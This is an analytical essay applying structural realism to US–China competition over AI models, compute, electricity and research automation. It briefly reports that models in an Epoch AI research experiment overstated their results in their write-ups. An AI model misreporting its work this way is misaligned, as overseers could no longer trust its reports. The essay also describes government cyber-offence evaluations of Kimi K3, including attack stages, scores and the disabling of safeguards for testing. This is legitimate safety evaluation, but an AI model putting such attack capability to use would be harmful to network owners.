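# Structural realism and great-power competition over advanced AI and critical infrastructure

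## What does structural realism say about great powers?

Structural realism, also called neorealism, is a theory of international politics that explains how great powers behave by the absence of any authority above them and the differences in power between them. Leaders, ideologies and forms of government matter much less in this theory. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In 2001 John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago published a harsher version, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. The political scientist Kirshner (2023), in *Addressing the China Challenge*, counts it among the two most influential realist approaches to relations between the United States and China, though he thinks it badly wrong. Structural realism in the philosophy of science is an unrelated doctrine.

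### Waltz's argument

Waltz noticed that states have kept moving between war and peace in much the same way, even as leaders changed and monarchies became republics. Leaders and governments that keep changing are a poor explanation for such a steady pattern. According to MIT's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of seminar notes, this is why he dismissed explanations based on individuals or types of government. He looked instead at how states are positioned relative to one another.

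In Waltz's account, any political system has an ordering principle, a division of labour and a distribution of capabilities. The ordering principle inside a country is hierarchy, where courts and police can make people keep their promises. Between states it is anarchy, which means that no authority above them can enforce agreements or protect them. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, as an Oxford University Press textbook guide for students explains, and trade, treaties and long stretches of peace all happen under it. But a state in trouble has no higher authority to turn to, so it has to provide for its own safety, which Waltz called self-help.

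Self-help largely rules out a division of labour between states. A baker can leave policing to the police, but a state that left its defence to a neighbour would depend on that neighbour for its survival. Every state therefore raises an army, collects taxes and guards its borders. Waltz called states "like units" because they do the same jobs, though with very different means. Structural realists therefore distinguish international systems only by how capabilities are distributed among states, and they pay less attention to who governs a state than to how strong it is.

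Waltz argued that competition shapes how states behave even when their governments do not reason this out. He borrowed this idea from economics, where a firm that ignores its costs fails whatever its managers believe, so the surviving firms behave as if they had studied the market. Similarly, states that ignore the pressures of anarchy suffer for it, and other states copy what works.

Waltz argued that anarchy and the wish to survive lead states to balance, which means building up arms or forming alliances to check a stronger or more threatening state. The strongest state is best able to harm the others, so they have reason to balance against it even if they dislike each other. Waltz meant this as a claim about tendencies across the whole system, and he denied that it could predict what a particular government would do in a particular year. That makes his version hard to test on a record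 as short as AI's. Mearsheimer's version does predict what individual great powers will do, so it is easier to test.

How balancing works depends on polarity, the number of great powers in the system. Waltz thought two was the safest number, because each superpower has one rival to watch and relies mainly on its own arms, which leaves less room to misjudge who will fight alongside whom. Mearsheimer agrees that bipolarity makes war less likely, and he sees the most danger when one of several great powers is strong enough to try to dominate the rest. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the chapter he added to *Tragedy* in 2014, he argued that continued Chinese growth would end unipolarity, with America as the only great power, and bring great-power politics back in full force.

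Anarchy also makes states care about relative gains, which are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. Waltz argued that even when a deal would make both countries richer, insecure states ask who will gain more, because the partner may one day use the difference to build weapons. Realists accept that rivals can still cooperate. Mearsheimer (2006), interviewed in *Conversations in International Relations*, pointed to the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War and to the 1939 pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

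### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

*Tragedy* builds its case on five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. Every great power has some offensive military capability, so each can hurt the others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers. Survival here covers both a state's territory and its control of its own domestic politics.
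5. Great powers are rational: they understand the system they live in and act strategically.

Nothing on the list makes a state aggressive by itself, but the combination does. A state that only wants to be left alone still has a neighbour with an army, as every state does. The neighbour may be friendly today, but the state can't be sure what its government will be like in fifteen years, and there is no higher authority to call for help if it turns hostile. (Mearsheimer calls this the "911 problem", after the American emergency number.) So the state has reason to be afraid. Its best protection is to be so strong that nobody dares attack it, and since strength is relative, it tries to gain at the neighbour's expense. The neighbour reasons the same way, so two states that wanted only safety end up competing for power. This is the tragedy that the book's title refers to.

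The argument depends mostly on uncertainty about intentions, as Mearsheimer knows. In the 2006 interview he objected to Waltz's claim that he needed only anarchy and the wish to survive. States that want nothing but survival, and know this about each other, have no reason to be afraid. Mearsheimer borrowed an image from the political scientist Randall Schweller, who said that nobody in a world that had never known crime would have any use for the idea of security. He seems right about this gap in Waltz's theory. He also conceded that, by the same reasoning, evidence of states reliably communicating their intentions would deal his own theory, offensive realism, "a mortal blow".

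Mearsheimer thinks dominating the whole world is practically impossible because armies have great trouble attacking across oceans. The most a state can realistically seek is regional hegemony, meaning it has no serious rival in its own part of the world. A state that achieves this then defends the existing order and works to stop any other state from dominating another region. The United States is the only modern example he recognises. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) extends the account to the next fifty years.

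In his theory, great powers also do not try to take everything within reach. He said in the interview that, as an American, he would ideally like the United States to be the only country with nuclear weapons. But he opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq because he expected a disaster and judged containment a much better option. "As much power as they can get" means as much as they can get without intolerable losses, and in any real case much of the argument will be about those losses.

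### Defensive realism and the security dilemma

Defensive realists share most of these premises but reject the conclusion. *The Best Defense*, a review of *Tragedy* in The National Interest, attributes the split to whether states "satisfice", meaning that they seek enough power rather than as much as possible. Waltz sides with those who think they do. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he argued, without appealing to human nature, that states ultimately care about security and that power is a means to it.

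Balancing gives states a reason for restraint, because a state that seeks dominance frightens others into arming and allying against it and may end up less safe than before. Kirshner, who is not a structural realist, makes this point with Mearsheimer's own cases, noting that four of the five modern states that bid for regional hegemony ended in ruin. Stephen Walt, another defensive realist, added that states balance against threats rather than power alone. They consider distance and perceived intentions as well as strength, which is why Britain in 1939 feared Germany and hoped for help from the United States.

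Defensive realists don't think restraint makes the world safe, though, because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis (1978) analysed the problem in detail in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A person can put bars on the windows at home without threatening the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut off the trade of any other country with a coast. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it could only be for attack, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because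 he had overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

The same article gives a smaller example involving infrastructure. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis noticed, he never considered the case in which neither country did.

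The severity of the security dilemma varies, and Jervis's explanation of why is the most useful part of his article for thinking about a new technology. It depends first on the offence–defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is 50 cents and the rival adds $1 billion, the state replies with $500 million, the rival responds with $250 million, and total added spending levels off at about $2 billion. If the answer is $1.50, each reply is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. Jervis also asked whether a state gains an advantage by striking first with the forces it already has. If it does, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

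The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons and its neighbours can see that it has. If they can't, and attack has the advantage, peaceful states have to behave like aggressors.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the truth. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European governments that attack worked, so before 1914 they lined up allies in advance, armed heavily and felt pressure to move first. When they attacked, they discovered that trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

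Jervis gave equal attention to how much a state stands to lose if it trusts a rival and is wrong. A state that could survive such a mistake can wait and see what the rival does. He cited the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first.

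Jervis's earlier work also explains why the dispute between the two schools matters in practice. Reassurance works better than threats when both sides in a rivalry want only security, because threats feed a spiral of fear, but if one side wants to expand, reassurance invites attack and firmness is needed. The MIT notes give the First World War as the standard example of a spiral and the Second World War as the standard example of failed deterrence. Mearsheimer grants that a state could, in theory, show it meant no harm by building only defensive weapons, but he thinks offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart in practice. Offensive and defensive realists therefore disagree largely about two factual questions: how reliably states band together against one that seeks more power, and how well they can tell whether each other's weapons are offensive or defensive. The answers may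 differ between technologies.

### How realists measure power

Both schools define power as a state's material assets rather than its influence over a particular outcome. Waltz's 1979 list included population, territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. Mearsheimer distinguishes only latent power, the wealth and population from which a state can build military force, and military power, the force it has actually built. He considers military power to be what counts in the end. A state's military power can remain out of proportion to its latent power for decades. Around 1900, for example, the United States had the world's largest economy but a small army.

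Mearsheimer measured wealth by iron and steel output together with energy consumption up to 1960, and by gross national product after that, choosing whatever best captured industrial strength in each period. He then compared states' shares of wealth, because relative power is a state's capabilities compared with those of its rivals. If a state with an economy of 100 grows by 2% a year and a rival with an economy of 60 grows by 6%, their economies will be about 122 and 107 after ten years. Both are richer, but a structural realist would say the first state has lost power, because its share of their combined wealth has dropped from 62.5% to 53%.

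Neither list includes technology itself. A new technology counts only if it makes a state wealthier, strengthens its forces, or helps it make better use of the people and resources it already has.

### Where AI and infrastructure come in

Applying structural realism to AI requires a few more terms. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough compute can then run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

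Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would cripple a society or its armed forces, such as power, communications, water, computing and key supply chains. Realists had reasons to care about these systems long before AI. Jervis observed that states that cannot supply themselves try to control resources beyond their borders, because no authority can guarantee them access in wartime. He thought this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

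Structural realism was built around military and industrial power, but by Waltz's standard it still applies in the age of AI as long as no authority arises above states. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he answered an earlier challenge to the theory's relevance. He accepted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed are gone, but he distinguished changes of the system from changes within it. He counted new means of transport, communication and war, including nuclear weapons, as changes within the system because states still had to look after themselves.

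That leaves three questions about AI. Does it shift relative power between states, above all between the United States and China? Do governments respond to it as either version of the theory predicts? And does control of the chips, minerals, cloud computing, grids, cables and data centres that AI depends on give one great power leverage over another?

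## How could a lead in AI become a lead in national power?

A lead in AI adds to a state's relative power only if the state can turn it into wealth or armed force before its rivals do the same. The state might do this by using AI to raise economic output, make its armed forces more effective, break into networks and uncover secrets, or speed up AI research itself, so that a small lead grows.

### Economic output

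Economic growth is probably the slowest way for a lead in AI to become a lead in national power, but over decades it may matter most, because states pay for their armies out of their wealth. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) notes that general-purpose technologies and long economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let ships work out their longitude and soon allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

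The value of a lead in growth depends on how long it lasts. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lets one grow at 20% a year while the other grows at 3%. The ratio of their outputs rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, every year. After ten years, the first economy is about 4.6 times as large as the second and accounts for 82% of their combined output. But if the second economy also reaches 20% growth after two years, the ratio stays at about 1.36, and the leader's share is only 58%. If AI adds just two percentage points to growth, even a ten-year lag shifts the ratio less than the two-year lag does in this example.

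| Years until the follower matches the leader's growth | Size ratio if the leader grows at 20% and the follower at 3% | Size ratio if the leader grows at 5% and the follower at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1.21 |

A follower that later matches the leader's growth rate still stays smaller. To catch up, it has to grow faster than the leader, which it might do if copying is cheaper than inventing.

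The lag that matters here is in economic growth, which can be very different from the lag in technology. A rival could match the leader's models within months but take ten years to get its factories and hospitals to use them. A country that never trains a frontier model could adopt someone else's quickly. So it matters a great deal whether economic leadership goes to the country that invents a technology or the one that puts it to use.

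### Inventing first or adopting widely

The older view is that the countries that invent new technologies gain the most power from them. As Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this view in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews, a state that dominates a key new industry has something like a monopoly and can use it to overtake its rivals. The standard example of such a "leading sector" is Germany's chemical industry in the late 19th century. On this view, states should watch who builds the best AI models and stop the technology from leaking.

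Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Economic leadership then goes to the country that spreads them most widely, whoever invented them. Spreading them depends less on a few brilliant scientists than on a large supply of ordinary engineers, which Ding calls skill infrastructure.

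He tests the two accounts against three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain pulled ahead because mechanisation spread through many industries. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.
- In the second, Germany had the celebrated chemists, but the United States became the productivity leader. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used almost everywhere.
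- In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors in the 1980s. By the older account it should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

He also compares a larger group of countries statistically, looking at whether training in software engineering goes with wider use of computers.

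The Japanese case is the most useful test, because the older account predicted a change of leader that never came. In the roundtable, however, David Kang of the University of Southern California argues that Japan had too few people ever to match the United States, and that its governments then put off the economic reforms it needed. Ding replies that the challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. His numbers support that, but they don't rule out that slow reform, rather than slow adoption of computers, held Japan back.

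Daniel Drezner of Tufts University raised a more practical problem. A general-purpose technology is much easier to recognise after it has transformed an economy than before. Ding answered that researchers have found early signs, for instance by counting how many different classes of patent mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted him to specify in advance which training systems work, instead of inferring from a country's success that its system was good. Ding conceded that he had not done this, and said that the form of the training changed from one revolution to the next while its function stayed the same.

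Ding also claims less than the title of his book might suggest. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he was asking how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology was the cause, and was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. A structural realist would still want to know how the leader turned its wealth into armed force.

If AI follows Ding's pattern, the shift in power will be slow. General-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity, which is why the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth of 20% a year would break with this pattern; even China averaged only about 9.5% a year from 1990 to 2019, by Kang's figures. If the pattern holds, the smaller growth boost in the table is more realistic, and being a year or two late with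 the best model would set a country back far less than being ten years late in using it.

But AI could break the pattern. Wei and Solingen ask whether it is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. I think this is the right question to ask about Ding's theory, which depends on the supply of human engineers. If AI systems can do the engineers' work, a country short of engineers could rent AI systems instead, and the scarce resource would be compute. As of late 2026, AI had not reached this point for office work in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

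*National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a broader version of this point. CSET thinks analysts should ask which assets AI will make more or less valuable, as well as the question most already ask, which is how much AI will improve what a state has, for example by making its aircraft 10% better. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel, and algorithms that need a lot of data may similarly favour authoritarian states that already watch their populations. If machines replace much human mental labour, a large population may count for less than it does in Mearsheimer's measure of latent power. That would also weaken Kang's argument, which gives population so much weight.

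### Military effectiveness

A state can also use AI in its armed forces without waiting for its economy to grow. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armed forces put into many kinds of equipment. If so, AI's effect on the balance of power depends on how well each military adopts it.

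His best example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals were the world's experts in battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Carriers were hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Similarly, both sides in the Battle of France in 1940 had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won because it had worked out how to combine them.

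Horowitz explains such cases by how much money an innovation takes to adopt and how much it disrupts the organisation. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's position. An armed drone that can fly from a carrier without a pilot is harder to adopt. The US Navy had a demonstrator, the X-47B, but spent its money on a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets. Horowitz thinks the leading military is often the most likely to make this mistake, because it believes it is ahead until its lack of imagination harms it.

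This complicates Waltz's view that states copy what works. Horowitz notes that Waltz expected military technology to spread quickly, while later research found that its spread was much more uneven. A military that fails to adapt may eventually suffer for it, possibly by losing a war.

Horowitz argues that how long a military lead in AI lasts depends on where the technology comes from. If military AI grows out of commercial products, it should spread quickly, as railways did in the 19th century, because companies everywhere have reasons to copy and sell it. Being first would then bring little advantage, and armed forces with similar software may go back to competing on numbers, for example with swarms of cheap drones. If the important applications, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, come from secret military research, rivals will struggle to copy them and the first adopter will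 keep its lead for longer. High computing costs would slow the spread in either case, although a trained model needs much less computing power to run than it took to train.

Horowitz limited himself to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, and frontier models have since become far more general. Their developers are companies with mostly civilian customers, which should help the models spread, but the extreme expense of training them should slow that spread. His framework therefore doesn't clearly predict how long a lead in the models themselves will last. It's more useful for understanding organisation. A rival that can buy or copy the same model may still be unable to reorganise its forces around it, and a lead in organisation can last for decades. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared a military that can't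 absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

Pruet and colleagues suggest two ways a lead in the technology might still matter, one of which is planning. Many military operations contain traps, where a move looks good until its consequences appear several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably predict eight steps ahead and the other's only five, the first side can set a trap that takes effect at the seventh step, and the other will fall into it. A modest difference in capability then has a sudden and large effect. But if every trap the first side can set takes effect within five steps, the same difference brings no advantage.

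A lead in AI could also become a lead in national power through military science. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, while navies would still be receiving submarines designed for the old pace of research. Such a lead would last only if the rival's scientists did not get the same help, and nuclear weapons might limit what the leader could do with it. Pruet and colleagues say this is an illustration. They found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and no sound way to project them forward.

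### Cyber operations and intelligence

AI may improve a state's ability to attack computer networks before it improves the state's economy or army. Pruet and colleagues use cybersecurity as their example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a narrow area but ordinary elsewhere. A state with such a system could find and exploit software flaws with fewer skilled people.

An advantage in finding flaws in a rival's systems tends to shrink with use. A flaw is valuable until the defender fixes it, and an attack that the defender notices shows what to fix. To stay ahead, a state has to keep finding new flaws faster than its rival finds and repairs them. The rival can use AI for that too, so the lead lasts only as long as the state has better models or installs repairs faster.

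A state may gain more by using AI to uncover its rivals' secrets. Pruet and colleagues distinguish facts about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from facts about the physical world, such as a trick used in a weapon. AI might infer the first kind from patterns in public behaviour and rediscover the second by doing the science again. Researchers have already rediscovered a state secret without AI or spying. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers found it independently. A state that used AI to work out how to locate a rival's submarines could benefit for as long as those submarines remained in service.

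Codebreaking is another case where the benefit could continue after rivals learn of the breakthrough. States can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. Replacing encryption throughout a government takes years, so even then a rival would stay exposed for some time. The research could also take place inside an ordinary-looking data centre, where outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

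Most of this remains conjecture. Pruet and colleagues present it largely as questions that AI companies should help answer, and they offer no evidence that any state has gained a lasting advantage this way.

Espionage also works against the leader. Horowitz lists it among the ways an expensive technology spreads, and the Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets is the famous precedent. A thief can copy an AI model's parameters, so a state that is behind in AI but good at breaking into networks could use that skill to shorten its lag in everything else.

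### Faster AI research

The fourth route could make all the others matter more. If AI does part of the work of building better AI, the leading country has better AI to help it build the next generation.

Suppose two countries progress at the same pace, with one six months ahead, and suppose AI triples the pace of research once it reaches a certain level. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eighteen. The rival then speeds up too and is still six months behind, but those six months now represent three times as much progress. If every improvement raises the pace again, the gap in capability keeps widening even though the delay stays the same.

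For the delay itself to grow, the leader needs something its rival lacks, such as more compute, and it has to keep its discoveries from leaking. The process fades out if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

A lead that compounded in this way would do much to revive the view that the country that invents a technology gains the most power from it. Machine tools helped make better machine tools, and computers helped design better computers, but people still did the inventing. If AI took over the inventing, a few months' head start could matter far more than it did in any of Ding's cases.

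The most detailed evidence on whether this has begun comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's own agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finish research tasks without human help. In October they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

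These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so a doubling in seven months, though fast, does not mean that research now goes twice as fast. An agent that instantly did half of a researcher's work would at most double that researcher's output, because the other half would take as long as before. Earlier results from the company, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, don't show a clear speedup either. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did.

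Epoch AI tested the harder part, having new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper, but they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

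The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. In autumn 2026 AI was doing a large and growing share of the work in AI research, but was much weaker at producing the kind of idea Epoch asked for. That should speed up the leading laboratories without yet setting off the runaway version of the process. However, Epoch tested only one invention, and such results go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment of public models by the evaluation group METR.

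Automated research still needs physical inputs. According to OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A country with more compute can run more agents and more experiments. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's compute would make discoveries decisively faster, but they have no answer. If ten times the compute led to only twice the discoveries, a country with a large lead in chips would gain only a modest lead in science.

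Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, sketch how shortages would slow the leader down. In their model, growth in AI creates a shortage of some input, the state invests to relieve it, and the new supply arrives after a delay. The delays differ between chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, so a country with plenty of chips can lack the electricity to run them. This explains why a leader's research might stall while a rival with a better electricity supply catches up. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to start fast and then level off, unless the country can import more of what it lacks. The model is a set of diagrams, without estimates of how long each delay lasts. It also assumes that a country's total computing capacity determines its power from AI, so it can't show that compute brings power.

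## Has AI changed the balance between the United States and China so far?

By late 2026, the United States had the strongest AI models and far more computing power for AI than China. Neither lead had yet made much measurable difference to how rich or how well armed the two countries were. China was ahead in electricity and manufacturing, so which country looks stronger depends on what one measures.

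In an October 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described the United States and China as near mirror images. The essay also appeared in Chinese as IPP评论's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). In their account, the United States has the best chips and models but lacks minerals and has an ageing power grid, while China has plenty of electricity and strong factories but can't make the most advanced chips. Companies can copy ordinary software at almost no cost, but frontier AI needs scarce energy, minerals, chips and capital, and a country that falls below some minimum in these can't compete at the frontier. They think the decisive question may be who can afford the race, rather than who builds the most advanced AI first.

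### Computing power

The gap is widest in compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026 (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). China had about 10%.

China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%. The two figures imply that the average AI chip in China does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere. One reason is that American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

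Epoch worked from customs records, relying on the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Smuggling is an obvious problem for this method. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. There may be other smuggling routes, but that sum is small compared with spending by the biggest American technology companies, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, put at about $670 billion in 2026 alone.

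The United States hosted nearly 75% of the leading AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie paper. Epoch AI reports a similar figure for ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because an American company can own chips in the Gulf and a Chinese company can rent chips in Southeast Asia. Still, the American share is at least 70% whether measured by purchases, location or ownership.

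China is also behind in very large data centres, which matter for training the biggest models. Liang reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, though that count includes sites still under construction. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has filled a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with its own products. Cottier estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

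China can do far more with AI than it could recently and still have lost relative power in compute, because the world's total is growing so fast. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a tenth of today's total equals about a third of everything that existed a year ago. China's own factories will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

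### The gap between the best models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the compute figures suggest, though the gap varies by test. According to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of the Stanford report, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the best American models in early 2025. By March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead.

Government testers found a much larger gap in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model whose parameters it planned to publish later that month. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well the model could attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

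One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model receives one of these flaws and tries to turn it into a working attack. It has to crash V8, then gain control of V8's memory, and finally run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker take over the machine. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

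| Test | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for the earlier stages of an attack, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing one. On the simulated network, it finished once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

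The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers get less help with attacks than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than the estimates for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

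One measure shows a gap of 2.7% and another a gap of 0 against 20, probably partly because long tasks magnify small differences. Suppose one model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. A test of single steps would show them three points apart. But if one mistake ends the attack, the better model finishes 52% of the time and the other only 19%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is smaller for them, but in the same direction.

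The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also matter. A company can use it to cheaply copy much of a rival's performance on common questions. It may work less well for long attacks on unfamiliar software, though the test results can't show whether this happened with Kimi K3.

Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026) that Britain's institute found the best open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed models on cyber tasks during 2026. This is compatible with Kimi K3's poor results, since a country can be catching up and still be well behind.

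The cyber tests seem more informative than the general score for judging power between states, because they measure something one state could do to another, even if the simulation is unrealistic. General scores are a better guide to which model a customer would be happy to use, and that matters for commercial competition.

### Electricity and money

China's clearest advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. In a reply to the Foreign Affairs essay, the economist Andrew Watt called China an "electrostate" and the United States a "petrostate", and thought this difference gave China a fundamental advantage for the future.

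China's extra electricity hasn't given it more compute because a data centre needs both chips and power, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. The extra electricity can partly make up for less efficient chips, which use more power for the same work, but it can't replace chips that China doesn't have. The United States has the opposite problem, with plenty of chips and a grid that is slow to connect them.

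Using a financial model, the Carnegie paper estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, so a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power if that lets it open a year sooner. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. China's capacity to add power quickly is therefore probably a more important advantage than its cheap power, and should worry Washington more if Chinese companies ever get enough chips to use it.

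The United States has so far made up for its weak grid by spending heavily. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This is higher than Carnegie's $670 billion because it covers the whole economy rather than just the biggest companies. American spending on data centres is already a larger share of the economy than spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s was.

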